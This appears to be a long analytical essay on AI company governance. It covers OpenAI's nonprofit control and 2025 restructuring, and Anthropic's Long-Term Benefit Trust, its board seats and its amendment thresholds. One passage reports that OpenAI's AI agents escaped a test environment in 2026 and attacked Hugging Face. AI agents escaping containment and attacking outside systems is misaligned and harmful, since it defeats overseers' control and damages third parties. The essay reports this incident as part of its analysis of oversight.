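Each explanation predicts something that OpenAI's records could confirm or rule out.

| Explanation | What we should see if it mattered most |
|---|---|
| Money | People with large holdings signed early, and recent hires with few units hung back |
| Loyalty | People would have followed Altman to a company that did not replace their units |
| The board's silence | People who knew what was in the memo were less willing to sign |
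| Peer pressure | Signatures arrived in bursts within teams, and an anonymous poll would have shown less support |
| Doubts about judgement | Signatures jumped after particular decisions, such as Shear's appointment |

The list of names cannot show whether equity motivated employees to sign the letter, because almost everyone signed. If 750 of 770 people signed, only 20 did not. Even if all 20 were in the half of the staff with smaller holdings, about 95 percent of that half would have signed, compared with 100 percent of the other half. The time of each signature would be better evidence, especially whether people signed before or after they knew that Microsoft would hire them. Private messages between employees would also help, but the trial produced mainly those of executives and directors.

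Most likely, the equity made staff very reluctant to accept a risk that the board had given them no reason to accept. If the board had fully explained the firing on Friday, some might have decided that it was worth what it cost them. They would have been much less likely to side with Altman so quickly and in such numbers if only their salaries had been at risk.

### What the founder's sacrifice could not protect

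Altman had no direct stake in OpenAI, and neither did most of the directors who fired him. This did not protect the board's decision, because the rule restricted financial interests only on the board. Several hundred employees who stood to lose money from the decision had not agreed to it and could make it unworkable. Altman's refusal of equity may have helped him, since nobody could say that he, like his employees, was fighting for his own shares.

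If OpenAI's directors had waited to fire Altman until the employee share sale closed, employees would have had some of their money in the bank and less to fear from a crisis. The directors could also have asked the buyers beforehand whether the sale depended on Altman. But such preparations take time and involve more people, and the directors were sure that Altman would undermine them if he heard anything. Anthropic's general counsel spent that Thanksgiving telling worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic.

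Employees have much more at stake now. Fore reports that OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025. That comes to about $6 billion, or 46 percent of revenue. Google, the next highest among large technology start-ups, paid about a sixth as much per employee before it went public, after adjusting for inflation. If the invented employee had kept all her units, her $3.2 million would have grown to about $32 million at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, before dilution.

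This growth would give staff even more reason to resist a board decision that threatened the share price, but it would also make them much more expensive to poach. If the $25 billion that Microsoft expected to pay in 2023 was mostly to replace equity, a similar offer at the 2026 valuation would cost close to $250 billion. No company could easily promise that much over a weekend.

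## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the control its nonprofit kept

In December 2024, about a year after employees forced OpenAI to take Altman back, a largely new board proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the company. The board dropped that plan in May 2025 and completed a different restructuring in October, after long talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit kept the power to choose the company's directors but lost its claim to all profits above the caps.

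### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI (2024) said that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors putting in such large sums wanted ordinary shares and a more conventional structure. It also objected that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". OpenAI had deliberately designed the structure that way in 2019, when it required every investor to accept that the mission came first.

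Under the December plan, a public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have had no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder.

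Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun reviewing the idea that October. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under Delaware law, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that removing the nonprofit's control would violate its founding purpose.

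OpenAI changed course on 5 May, when its chairman, Bret Taylor, wrote that the board had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general (OpenAI (2025)). Altman told employees that the nonprofit's control of the company "will not change". According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*, he also said the new plan worked well enough for investors to keep funding OpenAI. The plan gave investors ordinary shares without profit caps, so ending the caps seems to have mattered more to them than ending the nonprofit's control.

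### What the attorneys general obtained

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed an agreement on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object to the restructuring. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in the two documents. It most valued a rule that the company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. On other matters, such as lobbying, they can weigh the mission against shareholders' interests, whereas the old operating agreement put the mission first on every matter.

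| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit caps | Yes | None | None |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, by a 2023 report, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26% |
| Right to further shares | None | None announced | Yes, if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years |
| Who appoints the company's directors | The nonprofit managed the company through a subsidiary | Shareholders | The nonprofit alone |
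| Who removes them | As above | Shareholders | The nonprofit, or two thirds of shareholders within limits |
| Overlap of the boards | The nonprofit's board oversaw both | Not announced | Seven of the nonprofit's eight directors sit on both |
| Safety committee | From 2024, a committee of the nonprofit's board that could halt releases | No role announced | Stays with the nonprofit and can halt releases |

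The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company through Class N stock, which is unrelated to Anthropic's Class N shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or issue other shares that carry a vote on directors (with an exception for acquisitions).

Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against a removal, owners of about 90 percent of the other shares must support it. The removal would therefore need the support of Microsoft, which held roughly 27 percent. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

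The restructuring also changed how OpenAI can dismiss Altman. Shopifreaks reports that David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, said the new bylaws require the votes of two thirds of the company's non-employee directors, compared with a simple majority of the nonprofit's board before. Even so, four votes were enough to remove him at first, because the new company board started with six non-employee directors. Under the old rule, if all eight of the nonprofit's directors had voted and Altman had supported himself, five of the other seven would have had to oppose him. The three outside directors who voted to fire him in 2023 could also have met the new test without Sutskever, who was an employee.

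The nonprofit did lose its special authority over AGI, which had allowed it to withhold such a system from Microsoft and from the market. It now has only its safety powers and the right to choose directors.

### What the Foundation gained and lost financially

At the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares, about $167 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The total comes from a tax filing and makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026).

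The rights are presumably the warrant the Foundation received in the restructuring. A warrant entitles its holder to buy shares later at a set price. This one pays off if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 16.6 percent a year. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation would receive.

Whether the Foundation is better off depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The caps are secret, so suppose that investors and employees could have received $1 trillion in total before the nonprofit took everything else. The figures below exclude the warrant.

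| OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's share under the old caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $800 billion | $16 billion | $208 billion |
| $1.2 trillion | $200 billion | $312 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With these numbers, the old arrangement is better for the nonprofit once payouts pass about $1.35 trillion. The restructuring gave it much more money if OpenAI does fairly well, but much less if AI makes OpenAI richer than any company before it, the outcome the caps were meant for. Altman wrote in May 2025 that the caps had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. He may be right that competition makes such profits less likely. But if such profits had become very unlikely, keeping the caps would have cost investors little.

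### What became of the rule on directors' stakes

The October agreements do not bar directors from holding a financial stake. The California memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The company's own board decides who meets that standard. A director with OpenAI shares could qualify if the other directors considered the holding harmless, and public companies routinely pay outside directors in shares and still classify them as independent.

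The new test is stricter in one respect. Altman could count as disinterested under the 2019 rule, but he cannot count as independent now because he works for OpenAI.

The new agreements replace the 2019 limits on who could vote with a requirement that all the company's directors ignore shareholders' interests on safety questions. Outsiders can check whether a director owns shares if the company discloses it, but they cannot check what the director considered when voting. OpenAI's unpublished conflict-of-interest policy may still limit directors' shareholdings.

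Directors can have financial reasons to please OpenAI without owning any of it. In July 2026 the company appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that each runs a business that is a large enough OpenAI customer to be profiled on its website. The group argues that most of the directors have ties to OpenAI's business or other industry interests that could affect their judgment.

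The Foundation now stands to lose a lot of money if OpenAI is cautious. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation's equity would fall by about $14 billion at the end-of-2025 valuation. Directors are not allowed to weigh a shareholder's loss in a safety decision, even when the shareholder is a charity. But a sincere director might think that losing $14 billion for medical research would harm humanity, and so count the loss as relevant to the mission. The warrant adds to this temptation because it pays off only if OpenAI grows very fast.

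### How the nonprofit has used its powers

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested that model releases be delayed. He said its requests for more information had held up other releases, and that nobody had pushed back. This is useful evidence against Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who claimed that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Weissman also overlooked November 2023, when the nonprofit's board tried to impose its judgment and failed. But Kolter's testimony doesn't establish how long the delays were or whether OpenAI lost anything by them.

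A harder case came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server, OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, days before the attack. The committee can act only on what it is told, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it heard about these warnings. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company.

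Kolter is the only director who sits solely on the Foundation's board. He can attend the company's board meetings but has no vote there. The agreements required OpenAI to add a second Foundation-only director within a year, and it had not named one by September 2026, about a month before the deadline. The other Foundation directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to overrule or dismiss themselves if the Foundation disagreed with that board. The California memorandum requires them to receive annual training on their separate duties to each organisation.

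### Who can undo the new arrangement

OpenAI cannot cancel the California memorandum without the attorney general's written consent, and either side can take a dispute to court in San Francisco. These terms are much firmer than the 2019 announcement, in which OpenAI reserved the right to update its structure.

But the same memorandum leaves the decision to give up the Class N stock, "if ever," to the Foundation's board. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that weakens its rights. The attorney general could then sue, probably by arguing that the directors had breached their duty to the mission, but the memorandum does not give him a veto. Altman's promise that the nonprofit's control would not change therefore depends on the directors and on how hard the attorney general, an elected official,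 is willing to fight them in court. Several of the directors served on the board when it proposed ending that control in 2024.

### Did the original structure bind?

OpenAI failed to end the nonprofit's control despite having strong reasons to do so. It expected to need hundreds of billions of dollars, its board had publicly proposed a way to raise them, and Altman had discussed removing the nonprofit from "formal control" as early as 2022. On this evidence, the founders bound themselves in 2015 when they chose to start a nonprofit, whose assets are committed to a charitable purpose and whose conduct public officials supervise. Jennings and Bonta could not have intervened in the same way if OpenAI had started as an ordinary company.

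The opposite reading is that officials saved a commitment that OpenAI was ready to drop. The nonprofit's board, which was supposed to guard the nonprofit's control, had itself proposed giving that control up. Jennings's office says the May reversal followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta, and OpenAI also credits its conversations with them. Later that year, Taylor wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the changes made after those talks had left OpenAI and the public better off.

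A promise binds people if it holds after they stop wanting to keep it, so the need for outside pressure does not show that the structure was weak. But it does count against the idea that OpenAI's leaders still wanted the constraint. Altman was the only founder on the board by then, so this is mainly evidence about what he wanted in 2024 and 2025 rather than in 2015.

It is also unclear how much credit the founders deserve for the control the nonprofit kept. Attorneys general supervise all American charities, and the founders may have given this little thought. In 2019 OpenAI added promises that charity law did not require, including the profit caps and the limit on directors' stakes. The caps are gone, and the agreements replaced the limit with a looser test. The nonprofit's control survived in a reduced form because officials could defend it as belonging to the charity.

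Altman may have had a self-interested reason to accept that control. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk. Such rights often protect founders from shareholders. If most of the Foundation's directors are loyal to the company's management, their power to choose the company's board mainly protects those managers from Microsoft and other large investors. If Altman wanted to keep his job, he could therefore have welcomed the outcome, though this does not explain why the December plan would have given up that power.

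### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, warn in a 2026 paper that directors who can overrule investors to protect a mission may harm both the investors and the mission. Their main example, which Gioino (2026) describes in *Harvard Law*, is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

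In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states sold nearly $1 billion of their pension funds' Unilever holdings. Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the following months, though the dispute may not have caused all of the loss. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later spun off its ice cream businesses.

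Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, when the board tried to remove Altman for the sake of its mission, but he ended up in charge and most of his critics were gone. Fried thinks the restructuring did not solve the problem, because the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than the earlier ones. He concedes that they are unlikely to do anything drastic soon, but argues that a structure has to work for decades and under less agreeable successors.

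The comparison is weaker for today's OpenAI. Ben & Jerry's independent directors were in conflict with an owner that had its own board, whereas almost all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. This overlap makes both a public fight and a serious check on the company less likely. Fried also told Gioino that Altman selected the current board himself, but this is an overstatement, since Adam D'Angelo voted to fire Altman in 2023 and stayed on the board. The paper also covers only three companies, including Anthropic, whose arrangement had not yet faced a serious conflict.

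Fried doubts that anyone at OpenAI ever thought its structure was the best possible. He says OpenAI chose only to start as a nonprofit and has since done the best it could within that constraint. This supports the view that the 2015 decision did bind OpenAI, perhaps more than its founders expected.

### A stock market listing

Fried predicts that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, the company may ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. It would need their consent to end the California memorandum, and Fried notes that Altman is good at getting what he wants. The attorneys general would have less reason to agree than in 2025, since OpenAI has already raised enormous sums under the current terms.

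OpenAI is still private. Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying the company wanted to put safety and alignment first (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). Not For Private Gain had earlier said that a listing was reportedly planned for 2027 or sooner. Investors may be harder to please by then. In early December, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below the company's own projections.

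Selling new shares to the public would reduce the Foundation's 26 percent stake, but not its power to appoint directors, which comes from the Class N stock. OpenAI has not confirmed that this stock and the safety committee's contractual powers would remain unchanged after a listing.

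## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its power to elect directors

Anthropic, like OpenAI, lets a body with a public purpose choose most of its directors. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no stake in the company, and none of its trustees is a director. The trustees therefore have less reason to care about the share price, but they see less of the company from the inside.

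### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries

In 2021, Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its agreements with its first large investors. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to redesign it with outside lawyers. Anthropic then changed its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust can hold.

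In most trusts, trustees manage property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees manage it badly. Delaware also allows purpose trusts, which have a goal instead of beneficiaries. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, and its goal is the same as the company's stated purpose.

A trust without beneficiaries needs somebody else to hold its trustees to their duty. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic can do this, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. This protects investors better than the public, because the company and its investors would have good reason to sue trustees who were too strict but little reason to complain about trustees who were too lenient. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, answers to two attorneys general.

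The Class T stock originally carried a very small financial claim but now carries none, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic pays the trustees only for their time.

### How the trust chooses and informs its trustees

The trust has seats for five voting trustees. It also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware institution whose narrow role is to keep the trust under that state's law. Anthropic's board picked the first five voting trustees after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive first, but according to the lawyers' account, the company has no veto.

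Trustees serve one-year terms so that their fellow trustees regularly reconsider whether to keep them. This makes it easy to drop a trustee who does little, but also one who causes trouble.

The trustees can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse, for instance, to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. The company must also warn the trust before certain major actions. loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The warning gives the trustees time to act through the directors they elected, but they cannot stop the transaction themselves.

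These rights are useful, especially the right to ask for resources, since OpenAI's old board had few staff of its own. But trustees have to suspect a problem before they can ask about it. There may also be limits that outsiders cannot see. When loops wrote in October 2026, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or a separate voting agreement, which might oblige the trust to elect directors in certain ways.

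### The trust's slow start

The trust's power to elect directors was to grow as time passed and Anthropic raised money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic raised money so quickly that the trust gained the power to elect a majority much sooner. Time magazine, which saw the company's incorporation documents, reported in May 2024 that the trust would be able to elect two of the five directors that July and three that November. The trust filled those seats far more slowly than it gained the right to fill them.

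| Date | Seats the trust could fill | Directors it had in office |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 of 5 | None |
| May 2024 | 1 of 5 | Jay Kreps |
| July 2024 | 2 of 5 | Kreps |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | Kreps |
| May 2025 | 3 of 5 | Kreps and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix |
| February 2026 | A majority | Kreps, Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official |
| April 2026 | 4 of 7 | Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis |
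| May 2026 | 4 of 7 | Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan |

Liddell is in the table because loops inferred that the trust must have appointed him, as the other seats were taken. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust were now a majority of the board. This was about 17 months after the trust could first have elected a majority.

The trust's majority on the board lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Under the certificate then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least four months before the listing, he could have won any ordinary vote on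 which the two groups split.

A suspicious reader might conclude that the trustees were reluctant to use their power, or that the founders were reluctant to let them. loops complained that the trust "should really get on filling that vacant seat". The announcement of Narasimhan's appointment didn't explain the earlier delay. In 2023 Anthropic argued that a young company often works best with streamlined governance and that a gradual phase-in would let it correct mistakes. This is a fair argument for a slow schedule, but it doesn't explain why the trust fell behind its schedule.

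The number of seats may explain part of the delay. After Hastings joined, the trust had elected two of the board's five directors, and a third would have had to replace one of the Amodeis or Razavi unless the board grew. Anthropic enlarged the board to seven, so the trust got its majority and nobody had to leave. But the number of seats cannot explain why the trust took until May 2025 to elect a second director.

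The trust also had only three trustees between late January and July 2026, when it was choosing half of its directors. The trustees had other jobs, and few people are both qualified for the board of a leading AI company and free of conflicts of interest. These are ordinary reasons for delay, but they matter because the trust is supposed to be able to replace directors in an emergency.

### From AI safety to security and public policy

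Nine people have served as voting trustees.

| Trustee | Background | Served |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | Since 2023 |
| Kanika Bahl | International development | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism organisations | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | 2023 to early 2024 |
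| Richard Fontaine | National security policy | Since June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law; former justice of California's Supreme Court | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics; former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics; former dean of science at Harvard | Since October 2026 |

Christiano left to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute, and nobody with a similar career has replaced him. Anthropic said Fontaine would help it deal with AI's effects on national security. The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) describes Bernanke as a rare institutional heavyweight for a structure that critics still question. Stubbs comes closest to a technical specialist. He has written about how AI models can make research harder to reproduce, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher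 Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* dates his arrival to 21 October. He filled one of two vacancies, so the trust still had only four trustees a month before the listing.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its defenders can reply that trustees choose directors and do not inspect models. Bernanke spent eight years running the Federal Reserve, which has to resist politicians who want lower interest rates. That may have prepared him to resist a popular chief executive better than a career in machine learning would have. Anthropic (2026) argues that AI will affect global health, international security and society as a whole, so the trust needs people who understand more than technology.

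None of the directors the trust elected is an AI safety specialist, which weakens the reply. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell at the time of the filing. Narasimhan knows careful testing from overseeing the development of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. But he and Liddell must rely mostly on Anthropic's own staff to judge whether a model is dangerous, and a trust without safety researchers is poorly placed to notice if the staff are wrong. Adding one or two safety researchers as trustees would help a great deal and still leave at least three seats for other kinds of expertise.

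Cuéllar left the trust after about seven months to take a job at Anthropic, a move Social Science Space (2026) reported in August. Anthropic said that the trustees would choose his successor in the usual way. There is no sign that he was lenient with the company, but a trustee who hopes to work there has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders, even if he owns no shares. A waiting period between the two jobs would have removed much of the doubt about his independence.

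### What the trust can make Anthropic do

The trust can elect and remove the Class T directors and advise the board and management. It cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, veto the release of a model or vote on ordinary stockholder matters. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, adds that the trust does not set strategy or run the business day to day.

If Anthropic planned to release a dangerous model, the trustees would first have to learn of the plan and get enough information to judge the danger. They could then urge the board to delay the release. If the directors they had elected disagreed, the trustees could remove them and elect others, who could order the delay or dismiss the chief executive.

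The trust's threat to remove directors is credible only if the trustees can act quickly. A company can release a model within weeks of finishing it, but the trust left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months. If the trustees removed three directors without replacements ready, the stockholders' directors would control the board until the seats were filled. The trustees could prevent this with little effort by keeping a list of vetted people who have agreed to serve at short notice.

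Anthropic's public listing may have made the trust's majority less secure. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an automated summary of a CTV News report, says that the trust elects three directors and other stockholders, including the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. A Reuters report in The Standard partly supports this, saying that Anthropic used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

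If that summary is right, the trust can fill only three of the seven seats on its own. The founders could not choose the seventh director, but they could reject candidates until the trust offered one they liked. The registration statement describes the trust as "generally" having the authority to elect a majority, and that qualifier matters because the trust would need the founders' agreement to elect a fourth director.

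### Could Anthropic have its own November 2023?

Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, assured investors during OpenAI's crisis that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. Dario Amodei later said only that Anthropic's checks and balances made it "much harder".

Israel was right in November 2023, because the trust had not yet elected any directors. His claim was weaker by April 2026, when the trust had elected four of the seven directors. Four directors had been enough to fire Altman at OpenAI. If Anthropic's board decides such matters by simple majority, as boards usually do, the four trust directors could have dismissed Amodei even if the other three objected.

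Anthropic's structure removes some causes of the crisis. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors and no one could quickly replace them, whereas Anthropic's trustees could remove directors who had blundered. Investors had no seat on OpenAI's board, but at Anthropic they elect a director and, with enough votes, can change the trust. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, the Harvard scholars who compared OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, consider Anthropic's model better, although they do not think it has solved the underlying conflict (Fortune, 2026).

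Toner's argument that destroying OpenAI could serve its mission would be much harder to defend at Anthropic, because Anthropic's directors also have a duty to stockholders.

But the structure does little to prevent Anthropic's directors from handling a firing the way OpenAI's did. They could also act in a hurry, fail to explain themselves and lose the trust of senior managers. They have more experience of running large companies than OpenAI's directors had, which should help, but that advantage depends on whom the trustees choose.

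The structure also leaves employees with a great deal to lose. Shortly before the listing, Fortune ran a headline saying that it could make employees millionaires. A public listing removes one source of pressure, because employees can eventually sell their shares on the market and need not worry that a crisis will cancel a single tender offer. But it also lets them see immediately how much money a board decision has lost them. If Anthropic's shares fell by a fifth on the day the board dismissed Amodei, an employee with $5 million in shares would lose $1 million.

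Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. Amazon and Google had invested about $6 billion in Anthropic by 2024 and also develop AI, so either might offer to hire them, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's employees, though it would cost far more. Anthropic's employees can also combine their votes with the founders' to overrule the trust, an option OpenAI's employees lacked.

Israel was telling investors that the people responsible for the mission could not suddenly remove the chief executive, which investors wanted to hear because it made their money safer. But the harder it is for the trust's directors to remove Amodei, the less he has to fear from them if he puts profit ahead of safety.

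### What the founders gave up in 2023

The founders had no special voting shares in 2023. Their combined share of the votes at the time is not public. By 2026, each of the seven owned around 2 percent of the company, or roughly 14 percent together. Their stakes were larger in 2023, before later investors diluted them, but the founders could already expect their voting power to shrink.

Most founders in that position eventually lose control of the board to investors. The trust therefore took some seats that investors might otherwise have won, so the founders gave up less than it first appears. The founders may even have benefited, because trustees their own board had selected were likely to be more sympathetic to their aims than a venture capital firm. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the site AI Lab Watch, doubted that investors had lost much either, because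 Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

Still, the founders did give up power. Investors were eager to back them, so they could probably have bargained for extra votes and, without a trust, expected to choose the whole board. Instead, they accepted that people they could not dismiss would one day elect most of it. They first agreed to a version of this in 2021, before they knew who those people would be. They lost little power at first, because the trust elected nobody until 2024 and they kept two board seats and the top jobs.

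As far as is publicly known, the trust has never opposed the founders. Bahl and Robinson warmly praised Anthropic's leaders when they left in January 2026, and Robinson said he was grateful that the company remained in the hands of people who "care deeply about its mission". The trustees may agree with the founders on everything important, or they may argue with them in private, where advisers can often do the most good. The chairman of OpenAI's safety committee has testified that the committee twice asked for a release to be delayed, but no Anthropic trustee is known to have described anything similar.

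## The clauses that let others amend or override Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's trustees can lose their power over the board without their consent. The 2023 rules let a large enough group of stockholders change the trust. According to one careful reader of the filing, the terms of the 2026 listing let the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. The trust therefore binds the founders only to the extent that these powers are hard to use and belong to people who would hesitate to use them.

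### Three ways to put pressure on the trust

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation gives the Class T stock its right to elect directors, and the trust agreement governs the trustees who hold that stock, including their duties. Amending either document could weaken the trust. A change to the certificate could reduce the stock's rights, while a change to the agreement could alter the trustees' duties or whom they answer to.

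Morley and colleagues, the company's outside lawyers, explain that both documents use the same rules for changes that could materially alter the trust. The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change. Until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the directors could also agree on one without asking stockholders. A supermajority of stockholders can also make a change without the trustees' consent, and critics worry most about this last route.

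Third, the company, or stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, can sue to enforce the trust agreement. In a mid-2024 post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a blogger at AI Lab Watch suspected that this was a straightforward way to subvert the trust. The blogger later reported, in a comment on the forum version of the post, that an independent person had called the clause normal under Delaware law and relevant only if the trust broke its rules. The blogger had not verified this and remained somewhat suspicious.

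The usefulness of a lawsuit to investors depends on the trustees' duties. Morley and colleagues write that the trustees must ensure that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission. One commenter wondered whether this requires them to make sure Anthropic makes money. If it does, investors could sue trustees who installed new directors to stop a lucrative release. The investors might well lose, since the same duty covers the mission, but the trustees have other jobs and might prefer to avoid the lawsuit.

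### The thresholds in the 2023 certificate

The blogger obtained the certificate from the State of Delaware. It let stockholders approve a change to the trust's rights either by separate votes of three groups or by a single vote of all stockholders. Preferred stock is the kind investors bought, and Series A was the first large funding round, in 2021.

| How stockholders vote | Needed before November 2025 | Needed from November 2025 |
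|---|---|---|
| Three groups, which must all agree | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of the Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred |
| All voting stock together | 75% of the votes | 85% of the votes |

The Class T stock and non-voting preferred stock do not count in either kind of vote.

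Under the certificate, the trust would gain the right to elect a majority of the board on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising condition was met first, and the trust gained the right in November 2024. The higher thresholds applied only from the first anniversary of that date, in November 2025, so the lower ones stayed in force for the first year that the trust held this right.

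A change to the certificate also needed the support of at least 75 percent of the board. On a full board of five with three directors elected by the trust, four directors would have to agree, including at least two of the trust's three. On a full board of seven with four trust directors, six would have to agree, including at least three of the trust's four. The trustees could replace directors who seemed likely to give way.

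The board-approval rule protected the trust only if the trust filled its seats. For about a year before Reed Hastings joined in May 2025, Anthropic had four directors, and the trust had elected only one of them, Jay Kreps. If the rule counted sitting directors rather than authorised seats, the other three made up exactly 75 percent of the board and could have approved a change over his objection, though there is no sign that they considered it.

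The lawyers' account, in which stockholders can act without the trustees, is hard to reconcile with the board vote, because directors chosen by the trustees could block the stockholders. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* suggests that the lawyers may have meant the trust agreement. The blogger also found a clause that seemed to stop Anthropic from disempowering the holder of the Class T stock while that stock existed, but thought this reading "seems crazy". Delaware law makes it more plausible, since it generally gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter amendment that would harm its rights. Stockholders who wanted to override the trust might therefore find it easier to change the trust agreement than the charter.

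### Who could reach or block 85 percent

The holdings in Anthropic's prospectus give a rough idea of how the 85 percent rule would have worked just before the listing, assuming that each Class A share had one vote, that no other stock had any, and that the founders' new Class F share did not yet exist. Financial Express reports that each of the seven founders held between 3.6 and 3.7 percent of the Class A stock, which adds up to about a quarter.

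Opponents need more than 15 percent to block a change. Five founders together hold about 18 percent, enough to block one, while four would fall just short and need an ally. Everyone else holds about 75 percent, so even if they all agreed to change the trust, they would need at least three founders to join them.

This result depends on who can vote. According to The Tech Portal, Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, which valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion. Each stake was at least 9 percent of the company. But large strategic partners mainly hold Class N stock, which normally has no votes.

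| | Only Class A votes | Every share votes |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' part of the vote | About 25% | About 13% |
| Amazon's and Google's part | Depends on how much Class A they hold | Over 18% |
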